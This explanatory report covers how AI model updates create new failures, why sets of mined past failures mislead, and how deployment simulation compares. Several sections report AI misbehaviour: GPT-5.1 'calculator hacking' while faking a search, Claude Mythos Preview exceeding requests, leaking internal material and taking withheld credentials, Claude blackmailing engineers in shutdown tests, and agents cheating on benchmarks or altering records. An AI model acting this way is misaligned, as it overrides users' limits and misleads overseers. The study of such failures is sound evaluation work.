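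### Updates to current language models

The best recent measurements are in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), which ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted a question as reliably changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points.

| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
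|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

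GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on all three tests. It was reliably better on 92 of the 900 questions but reliably worse on 56.

These shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent and left out several well-known ones where most questions always passed or always failed. But the changes themselves are real. When Xu and Wu shuffled the labels showing which model had given which answer, their method found no reliable changes.

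Even an unchanged model will fail some cases it passed before, so repeated runs matter here as they do with old failures. A developer can measure this baseline rate of new failures by rerunning the predecessor on the cases it passed. Xu and Wu cite research on small open models in which comparing single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

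The choice of grader can also create or remove new failures. On the instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict grading. With a looser grader that ignored small formatting differences, the gap was 0.04 points. The strict result matters to a company whose software reads the replies automatically, because formatting errors that a person might not notice in a chat window can break the program.

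Language models used as graders also develop new failures when a developer upgrades them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. A developer that upgrades its grader and its chatbot together therefore can't tell whether the grader or the chatbot caused a new failure. It should grade the old and new chatbots' replies with the same version of the grader.

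Sheng and Lu studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Across five updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. On a set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The new-failure rate was therefore at least 8% in every update, though the counts are small and each model had only one attempt at each problem.

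Developers could do much less testing if they could predict which of the old model's passes would become failures. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the old model's confidence. On one multiple-choice test, the old model had been less confident about a case that later failed than about one that still passed in 74% to 84% of comparisons. On the 164 programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. No other signal worked well for every task and update. Retesting only the passes with the lowest confidence would therefore miss many new failures.

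### Training methods that preserve old successes

Developers can train a new model to keep what the old one got right. Focal distillation, a method from Yan and colleagues, trains the new model on the correct answers and also penalizes it when its outputs differ from the old model's. In their main experiments, the penalty was six times as heavy on examples the old model had classified correctly, so training put less pressure on the new model to copy the old one's mistakes.

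For the two copies of ResNet-18, this reduced the NFR from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the new copy's error rate only from 30.3% to 30.5%. The drawbacks were larger in the move to ResNet-50, where one version of the method cut the NFR from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.3% and lowered the fix rate from 31% to 23%. A developer that tested only old failures would see the lower fix rate but not the lower NFR.

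Averaging the outputs of many models works better. When Yan's team used groups of 16 ResNet-18s as both the old and the new model, the NFR fell to 1.7% and the error rate fell too. But running a group takes about sixteen times as much computation as running a single ResNet-18.

Cai's team had the new parser propose several answers and the old parser choose among them. This reduced negative flips more than distillation or averaging did and could also improve accuracy, but the developer has to keep running the old model.

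*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for updates that add categories. The method adjusts training so that the new categories interfere less with the old ones, and it has the model learn from both its predecessor and a separately trained new model. On ImageNet, the NFR on the old categories fell from 9.2% to 6.1%, and the error rate over all categories stayed at about 33%. The main extra work is training the second new model.

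Another option is to send risky requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests and found that it helps only if the old model answers more of them correctly than the new model would have. Only one of the three trials they describe showed a clear net benefit, of 1.8 percentage points.

All these experiments used image classifiers, parsers or fairly small language models. They show that developers can avoid some new failures by giving up some fixes, but they are weak evidence of how good that tradeoff would be for a model like GPT-5.5.

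### Bug fixes that cause bugs

Programmers have long known that repairing one fault can cause another. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD, and found that at least 15% to 24% of the sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were themselves faulty and affected users. For bugs involving the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% of the fixes were faulty. One reason was that programmers didn't know the code well enough, and 27% of the faulty fixes came from people who had never worked on those files before.

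A faulty fix may leave the original bug in place or break something else. A test for the original bug can catch the first problem but not the second, so programmers also rerun the tests that passed before the change.

SWE-bench, the collection of programming tasks from which OpenAI chose SWE-bench Verified, follows this practice. Each task has at least one test that failed before the original programmers' repair and passed afterward. Most tasks also have tests that passed both before and after, with a median of 51 per task. A model has to pass both kinds. If SWE-bench used only the first kind, a model could get credit for fixing a date calculation even if it broke the login page.

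The case for rerunning old passes is even stronger with AI models. A programmer who changes the date calculation can usually see which other parts of the program depend on it. Training changes numbers that the model uses for many unrelated tasks, so nobody can list which tasks a change will affect. The retrained ResNet-18 had thousands of new errors although nobody had tried to change its behavior.

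### Calculator hacking

A new model can also fail in ways its predecessor never did. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) identifies only one new kind of misaligned behavior, calculator hacking, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its rate with GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behavior in the study.

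A test set made from GPT-5's failures would have been unlikely to reveal this behavior. GPT-5 had presumably handled the ordinary requests that triggered it acceptably, so nobody would have saved them. Even if one had entered the set for another reason, its grader would have checked for GPT-5's mistake instead of the new behavior.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI could have found calculator hacking before release by having GPT-5.1 answer a representative sample of GPT-5's conversations and searching the replies for unfamiliar problems. They ran this check only after the release, when they already knew about the behavior. They call the result limited evidence because it rests on a single, relatively common behavior.

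Examples of a new failure are worth saving because the failure can become more common in later models. Calculator hacking, for example, occurred in about 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 but in about 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. A developer that had stopped testing for it because GPT-5.2's rate was low might have missed the increase.

### What internal use of Claude Mythos Preview revealed

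Anthropic deliberately looked for new failures in Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour testing period in February 2026, before staff could use an early version as a coding agent. About a dozen groups of tests ran in parallel. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, an automated auditor tested it in invented scenarios, and researchers replayed a week of real coding requests from staff.

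The tests showed no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and the team recommended going ahead. The tests did reveal some problems, such as the model's tendency to make up steps it had not completed. But Anthropic says the most concerning behaviors emerged only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

There were a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job at the company, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In several cases, it searched the memory of running programs and took login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

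Anthropic gives several reasons why the tests missed this. The automated auditor had trouble faking the very long sessions in which the worst behavior occurred. Much of that behavior was rare, so finding it would have taken many transcripts. Limiting access to a small group kept the test safe but reduced the variety of work the model was used for. The short deadline encouraged the testers to look for the most blatant failures.

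The early versions were also less prone to unwanted actions than their predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, the final model cheated slightly less often than any earlier Claude model. A test set made from Opus 4.6's failures would therefore probably have shown a real improvement.

Anthropic attributes the added danger mainly to the model's greater skill and the new uses this made possible. Staff gave it harder tasks and more access, and checked on it less often. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner would, because the expert leads them up harder climbs.

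Anthropic changed the model's training in response, and it reports no equally severe incidents with the final version. It plans to repeat the testing period for future models, with more tests that run inside the software staff use.

### Claude Code's quality problems

A product can also develop new failures even when the underlying model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

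- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
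- On April 16, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic's tests had detected the effect of the first change, which was slightly worse results at medium effort. Anthropic decided that the faster replies were worth it, but users disagreed.

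The deletion bug is a better example of a hidden new failure. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for the company to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. A set of Claude Code's earlier failures would have missed the bug unless one of the saved cases happened to involve resuming a session that had been idle that long.

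The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic could therefore have detected the failure before release, but not with the tests it had chosen to run. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions and to release risky changes gradually.

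Anthropic found all three problems through user complaints, although at first it had trouble distinguishing those complaints from normal variation in feedback. Test cases made from the complaints can help catch the same problems in the next version, but they didn't exist before this version was released.

### Human crashes and driverless cars

When a driverless car replaces a human driver, the human is the predecessor, so a collection of fatal crashes involving human drivers is a failure-mined set. Researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo have used such a collection for evaluation.

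Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's operating area at the time. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software driving one of the vehicles. In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided the crash every time. In another 39 it replaced the other driver, avoiding 32 of the crashes and making 4 less severe. In the remaining 3, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind, and the outcome hardly changed.

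The software avoided the crash in 84 of 91 simulations, a fix rate of 92%. This was good evidence that it would not repeat many of the mistakes that kill people on the road, such as speeding or running a red light. But the simulations could not show how often the software would crash where a human would have driven safely, because the set contained only cases in which people had crashed.

Waymo's record on the road does include such crashes. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure subtracts any new crashes from the ones avoided, so it is much better evidence of overall safety than the simulations. It is not directly comparable to the percentage from the simulations, which covers fatal crashes in a single city.

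Even the road record leaves out some new failures. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not add to its count of injury crashes.

The simulations of fatal crashes did not reveal that the software could fail to stop for a patrol car blocking the road. Most human drivers know to stop in that situation, so the mistake would rarely, if ever, lead to a fatal crash that researchers could reconstruct. Finding it in advance requires testing the software in situations that people handle easily, including road works and police roadblocks.

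## Training on the failures that later serve as the test

Developers often train the successor on the same failures they later use to test it. This is a sensible way to repair known problems, but it changes what the fix rate measures. The successor may have learned those particular cases and still fail on new cases of the same problem.

### Three ways saved failures reach the successor

The most obvious way for a developer to train on these failures is to add the saved prompts and correct replies directly to the training data. Suppose a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine for a child who weighs 20 kg. After training on the corrected reply, it may get that dose right but get the dose for a 25 kg child wrong. The saved cases or their solutions can also enter the training data by accident if they are public, which is probably how GPT-5.2 came to recall the `edit_only` parameter.

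If a share *a* of the test cases was in the training data, then

F = a × (fix rate on trained-on cases) + (1 − a) × (fix rate on the rest)

If half the test cases were also used in training, and the fix rate is 95% on those and 35% on the others, the overall rate is 65%, which is 30 percentage points away from the rate on either half.

A developer can also train on close variants of the saved cases. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025) describes a system that finds patterns in a model's errors on a validation set and designs new training data to address them. The system never trains on the validation examples themselves, which rules out simple memorization, but the new data still target whatever errors that set happened to contain. According to *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a language model asked to write new examples from a single failure tends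 to change only the wording and keep the names, structure and reasoning.

In the third way, a developer builds several candidate models, scores each one on the failure-mined set and releases the best, without training any of them on the cases. Suppose 20 candidates would each fix 60% of failures of this kind, and their results vary independently. On a set of 50 cases, the best candidate will score about 73% on average, although it is no better than the others. On 500 cases, it will score about 64%. Running the winner again on the same cases removes only part of this overestimate, because the set also happened to contain cases that favored the winner.

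Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) acknowledge this bias in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents searched for training methods that reduce problems such as deception. Chen and colleagues note that the best of roughly 150 scored methods has an inflated score. They also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that chance would raise its score and building training data to imitate the benchmark.

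### Program repair

For more than a decade, software researchers have studied the difference between passing the tests and fixing the problem. Automated program repair tools search for a change to a faulty program, called a patch, that makes it pass a given set of tests. A patch overfits if it passes those tests but fails others that check the same requirements.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how often this happens, using 998 buggy programs that students had written for six small assignments in a first programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers produced the other mostly with a tool that analyzes a correct solution.

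Smith's team gave two repair tools the instructor's tests and held back the other tests. GenProg combines and mutates candidate patches, and TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits. Each tool found a patch for nearly 60% of the programs it tried to repair. Every patch passed all the tests the tool had used, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The mean was 69% for GenProg and 72% for TrpAutoRepair.

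One patch shows how narrow a repair can be. The assignment was to return the middle of three numbers, and GenProg worked from six automatically generated tests. The student's program failed on 2, 0, 1. GenProg's patch made it return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, so the patched program passed them all. Given 6, 2, 8, it returned 8 instead of 6. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the original program had failed only one.

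More thorough tests led to better patches. But when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. A deployed AI model also handles most requests correctly before anyone tries to repair it.

The students overfit too, and the difference between them and the tools was not statistically significant. They never saw the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked and learned how many tests they had passed. A developer who tries one candidate model after another and looks only at the score is in a similar position.

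These were small programs and old tools, but later research found the same problem elsewhere. Le, Thung and colleagues found overfitting in tools that derive patches by analyzing a program's logic instead of searching at random. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) confirmed earlier findings that most generated patches overfit, whichever repair method produced them.

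### Patches written by language models

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models on 449 tasks from real software projects. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the description of the problem. If the patch failed the test, the model saw the results and could revise the patch, the test or both, up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the project's own hidden tests.

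| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the visible test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
| Additional patches that passed after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |

The patches that passed only after revision were much less reliable. For Claude, revision seemed to solve 22 more tasks, but only 8 of those patches passed the hidden tests. One of the 8 tasks had been solved already, and revision broke the solutions to 2 others, so the net gain was 5 tasks.

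Hiding the visible test and telling the model only whether it had passed did not solve the problem. In the version that revealed least, 8 of Claude's 14 newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests. The researchers did not separate bad patches from bad tests, so errors in the generated tests may explain some of the disagreement. Both models are now old. Neither was trained on the tests, so the experiment is best read as evidence about repeated revision against a fixed check.

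A test can accept a narrow patch even if the model never sees the test. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches left out a step that converts a password to text but still passed, because the original test used only text passwords.

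Some of those rejections may be mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that before the main evaluation, Yu's team found 53 tasks whose new tests required particular details of the reference solution, and had to revise or remove those tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the reference. Its researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on 51. The 20% rejection rate is therefore evidence that weak tests let bad patches through, but not a precise measure of how many.

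### The pesticide paradox

Farmers who keep using one pesticide end up with the insects it doesn't kill. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, applied this idea to software and called it the pesticide paradox. Any method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't find. Beizer concluded that "test suites wear out", because programmers learn from the bugs the tests reveal and stop making those mistakes. This happens faster when the feedback is better.

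Feldt (2013) looked for this effect in *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?*, which studied a system of more than a million lines of code at the telecommunications company Ericsson. The data covered 1,620 tests and more than half a million test runs. In the larger of two groups, tests failed 11.0% of the time in their first year, 4.7% in their second, 1.3% in their third and 0.3% in their fourth. The failure rate halved in about 5 months in one group and about 12 months in the other. Ericsson kept running nearly all the old tests.

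This is only one system, and the decline may have occurred because the software had fewer bugs. But when tests almost never fail, the developer learns little from them about bugs they weren't written to catch.

Methods that keep producing new tests seem to stay useful for longer. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) cites research in which Google's OSS-Fuzz service found a burst of bugs when a project joined, then new ones at a constant rate for as long as the project stayed. About 77% of the later bugs came from recent code changes, so a set of old failures would be unlikely to include them.

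A test set built from an AI model's failures can lose its value in the same way. If the developer trains against it for several generations, the fix rate will approach 100%. After that, the set is useful only for checking whether old problems have returned.

### Repairing one failure in a language model

In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models acting as agents did harmful things to reach a goal or avoid being shut down, such as blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares a narrow patch for this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4 with a broader repair.

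The first training set consisted of tens of thousands of generated scenarios similar to the tests, with examples of an assistant resisting the temptation. Training on it reduced the model's rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, even though the results on the original tests look like an almost complete fix. They call such training risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

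The next dataset looked quite different from the tests. In these conversations, it was the user who faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the original tests as much as 85 million tokens of imitation tests did, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The training data were so unlike the tests that memorizing a pattern can't easily explain the gain.

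Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models, on the imitation tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models also differed from it in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. Anthropic later explored new simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

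Some repairs do generalize. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents tried to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, they tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test examples. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on larger models and reduced the bad behavior in nearly all open-ended audits.

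The variety of benchmarks appears to have helped the improvements generalize. The jailbreak tests, for example, disguised harmful requests in three ways, so a method had to handle all three. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

Other repairs fix one pattern and leave the rest mostly unchanged. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) examined an agent model before and after fine-tuning, on 58 tasks with three runs each. The fine-tuned model repeated steps less often, and 23% of its runs had none of the failures the researchers looked for. Even its worst round had a higher share of these failure-free runs than the original model's best. But the rates of other individual failures, such as not checking its work properly, stayed within the range of the original model's variation. Without repeated runs, the researchers might have mistaken noise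 for further improvements.

Repeated repair can also lower performance. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses a small model's errors and retrains it. Performance usually rose for two to four rounds, then fell as the model overfit to increasingly narrow slices of data. On a trivia test, the system found that 89% of one model's failures came from missing factual knowledge, and it stopped training. Training the model on those answers would presumably have raised the fix rate without helping on other questions, because learning one country's capital doesn't help with another's.

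### How to tell a patch from a repair

A developer can distinguish the two by keeping some failures out of training. It isn't enough to set aside a random tenth of the cases, because many of them may be near-copies of cases that stay in. The developer has to hold out whole causes as well:

1. Before training, group the failures by cause.
2. Choose some groups at random and keep them out entirely.
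3. Split each remaining group into training cases and test cases, with near-copies on the same side.
4. Freeze the training data, and keep collecting the predecessor's failures after that date.
5. Run both models several times on all the cases, with the same grader.

Developers also must not use the held-out cases to write variants or to choose among candidate models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

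Grouping failures by cause takes some care, because the same cause can produce failures in different apps. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution* describes an agent that had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five but missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. On the payment app Venmo, it accepted two of ten requests for the same reason. If the developer grouped these failures by app and held out Venmo, training on the Spotify case could fix both, and the result would look like an improvement on a new kind of failure.

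Here is an invented example. A developer has 200 trained-on cases, 200 held-out cases with the same causes and 200 cases from causes it kept out entirely. The predecessor passes 30% of each when it runs again. The developer then tests three possible successors:

| Fix rate | Trained-on cases | Same causes, held out | New causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor, run again | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Successor X | 95% | 35% | 30% |
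| Successor Y | 90% | 80% | 35% |
| Successor Z | 75% | 72% | 68% |

X has mostly memorized its training cases. After correction for the same-model fix rate, it removed 93% of the repeatable failures in the first column but only 7% in the second. Y has repaired the known causes, and Z has improved more generally. A developer who looked only at the trained-on cases would choose X, even though it is the worst of the three on everything else.

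The numbers in the last column are less certain than 200 cases would suggest, because failures with the same cause tend to be fixed together. If each group has m cases and the correlation within groups is r, the effective number of cases is

200 ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With four groups of 50 and a within-group correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is about 19, and a fix rate of 35% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With 40 groups of 5 and the same correlation, the effective sample size is 111 and the standard error is under 5 points. Holding out many small groups is therefore better than holding out a few large ones.

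Failures from after the training date are a useful check on the grouping, since nobody could have trained on them. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) takes a similar precaution by identifying phrases that often appeared in a small model's failed attempts at math problems, such as "Let's recheck", and then measuring their effect only in later training steps. Attempts with these phrases succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. After extra training on ordinary text containing such phrases, the model used them more often and succeeded more often when it did. It had learned to recheck its work properly, whereas a narrow patch might only have taught it to avoid the words.

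The held-out cases lose their value if the developer keeps using them to make decisions. Chen and colleagues used their separate benchmark to choose which method to test further, so their final test was the open-ended audits, which had played no part in any choice.

### Why public benchmarks have held up better than expected

After years of competition on the same public test, scores seem to remain more meaningful than most machine learning researchers feared. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined SQuAD, a popular reading comprehension test on which scores had risen from around 50 to over 95. Miller's team repeated the original procedure to create new questions, ran models from the public leaderboard on them, and found no evidence that the models had overfit to the old test. Miller cites similar findings for ImageNet, the MNIST set of handwritten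 digits, and competitions on the website Kaggle.

One reason may be that competing models tend to make the same predictions. If 20 candidates give nearly identical answers, chance can't raise the best score far above the rest. Miller proved that this similarity limits overfitting.

These results are good evidence that choosing models by their scores often does less harm than the earlier calculation for 20 independent candidates implies. They are weaker evidence about failure-mined sets that the developer also trains on, because that training gives the model the answers. The researchers who competed on SQuAD trained on separate data and used the test only for scores. Failure-mined sets can also be very small, and chance affects a score on 50 cases more than a score on thousands.

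Similarity between candidates probably also gives less protection against picking a winner by luck. Suppose two candidates agree on 950 of 1,000 ordinary cases, and all 50 disagreements fall among the 100 cases that the predecessor failed. The candidates agree on 95% of the full set but only 50% of the failure-mined one, so luck can create a much larger gap between their scores on the failure-mined set. Real disagreements won't be this concentrated, but they are likely to be more common on cases that an earlier model failed.

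A developer can check its own set the way Miller checked SQuAD, by collecting new cases with the same procedure and comparing scores on the old and new cases. It should test the predecessor as well as the successor, because Miller found that even small changes in the source of the questions lowered scores for all models. If both models do worse on the new cases, those cases are probably harder. If the predecessor passes 30% of each set while the successor passes 80% of the old set and 45% of the new one, the successor has probably overfit to the old set.

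## Failure-mined prompts compared with deployment rates in the GPT-5 series

OpenAI has compared a failure-mined set with what its models later did in real use. In the 13 cases where a failure's real rate changed most, the set showed the right direction of change in 7. Deployment simulation, which tests the new model on a random sample of ordinary conversations, was right in 12.

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI team that studied calculator hacking, made this comparison. Their failure-mined set is the Production Benchmarks, which they call Challenging Prompts and describe as production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The comparison is unusually direct evidence about such a set, but it covers only three updates and nine kinds of failure, and one of the nine accounts for much of the difference between 7 and 12.

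### How deployment simulation works

The developer takes real conversations with the current model and has the new model write the next reply:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model reply to each message.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Count the known kinds with automatic graders. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for real use.
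5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If 40 of 200,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. A failure rate on a mined set doesn't give such a forecast, because the set's prompts are unusually hard.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

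Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. For its internal coding agents, OpenAI uses another language model to generate the tools' responses. This model has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared pairs of real and simulated continuations, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time if the tool model had none of these resources and 49.5% if it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI has since simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

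### Models, conversations and categories

The study covers the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. It uses about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of the others, for a total of roughly 1.3 million. They come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat better than they describe ChatGPT as a whole.

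Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and unsafe replies about self-harm. The other nine mostly involve dishonesty, such as inventing tool output or claiming to be working in the background. The mined set has comparable scores for only nine of the eleven content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three updates.

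For each comparison, Williams and colleagues checked whether the failure rate on the mined set moved in the same direction as the rate in real use, and did the same for the simulated rates. The mined set's score covers all its prompts, so this check does not strictly test a fix rate.

### Which way the failure rates moved

Across all 27 comparisons, the mined set correctly predicted the direction of change in 16 and the simulation in 20. The 13 cases mentioned above are those in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The table gives simulated and real rates per 100,000 replies for some of the most informative results. "Wrongdoing" means helping with illegal acts.

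| Update | Category | Failure rate on mined set | Simulated rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1 | Harassment | 24.1% → 29.4% | 27.5 → 38.6 | 32.0 → 70.4 |
| GPT-5 to 5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | 12.6 → 9.9 | 9.4 → 7.2 |
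| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Even when the mined set correctly showed an improvement, it could greatly exaggerate the size. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the set's prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but the failure rate in real use fell by only 14%. For sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.2 cut failures on the set by 90% and failures in real use by 23%.

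The results for sexual content are worse. The mined set suggested that GPT-5.2 would produce about 40% less of it, and the simulation also predicted a fall, but the real rate rose by 67%.

### How much depends on extremism

Three of the mined set's six misses on large changes are in extremism, where all four models passed every prompt. Williams and colleagues reasonably count these ties as wrong, since a developer who saw two perfect scores would have expected no change, while real extremist content rose 5.6-fold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. But a tie is a different error from predicting a fall when the rate rose.

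With extremism excluded, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 large changes and the mined set in 7. Over all 24 remaining comparisons, the simulation was right in 17 and the mined set in 16.

The simulation's own success with extremism depends on very few replies. If each simulation covered about 200,000 conversations, rates of 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000 mean roughly one and two failures, allowing for a small adjustment that OpenAI makes to low counts. The other two updates also depend on a difference of about one reply. The probability of getting all three right by luck was one in eight.

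The set may also be too small to detect changes in extremism. In OpenAI's July and August 2026 scores for this category, every model's result matches a whole number of failures out of 53 prompts. A model that failed such prompts 1% of the time would still have about a 59% chance of passing all 53.

### Predicting the rate itself

A developer also wants to know how often a failure will happen. To get such a forecast from the mined set, the team fitted a line for each category, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

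log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the mined set) + β

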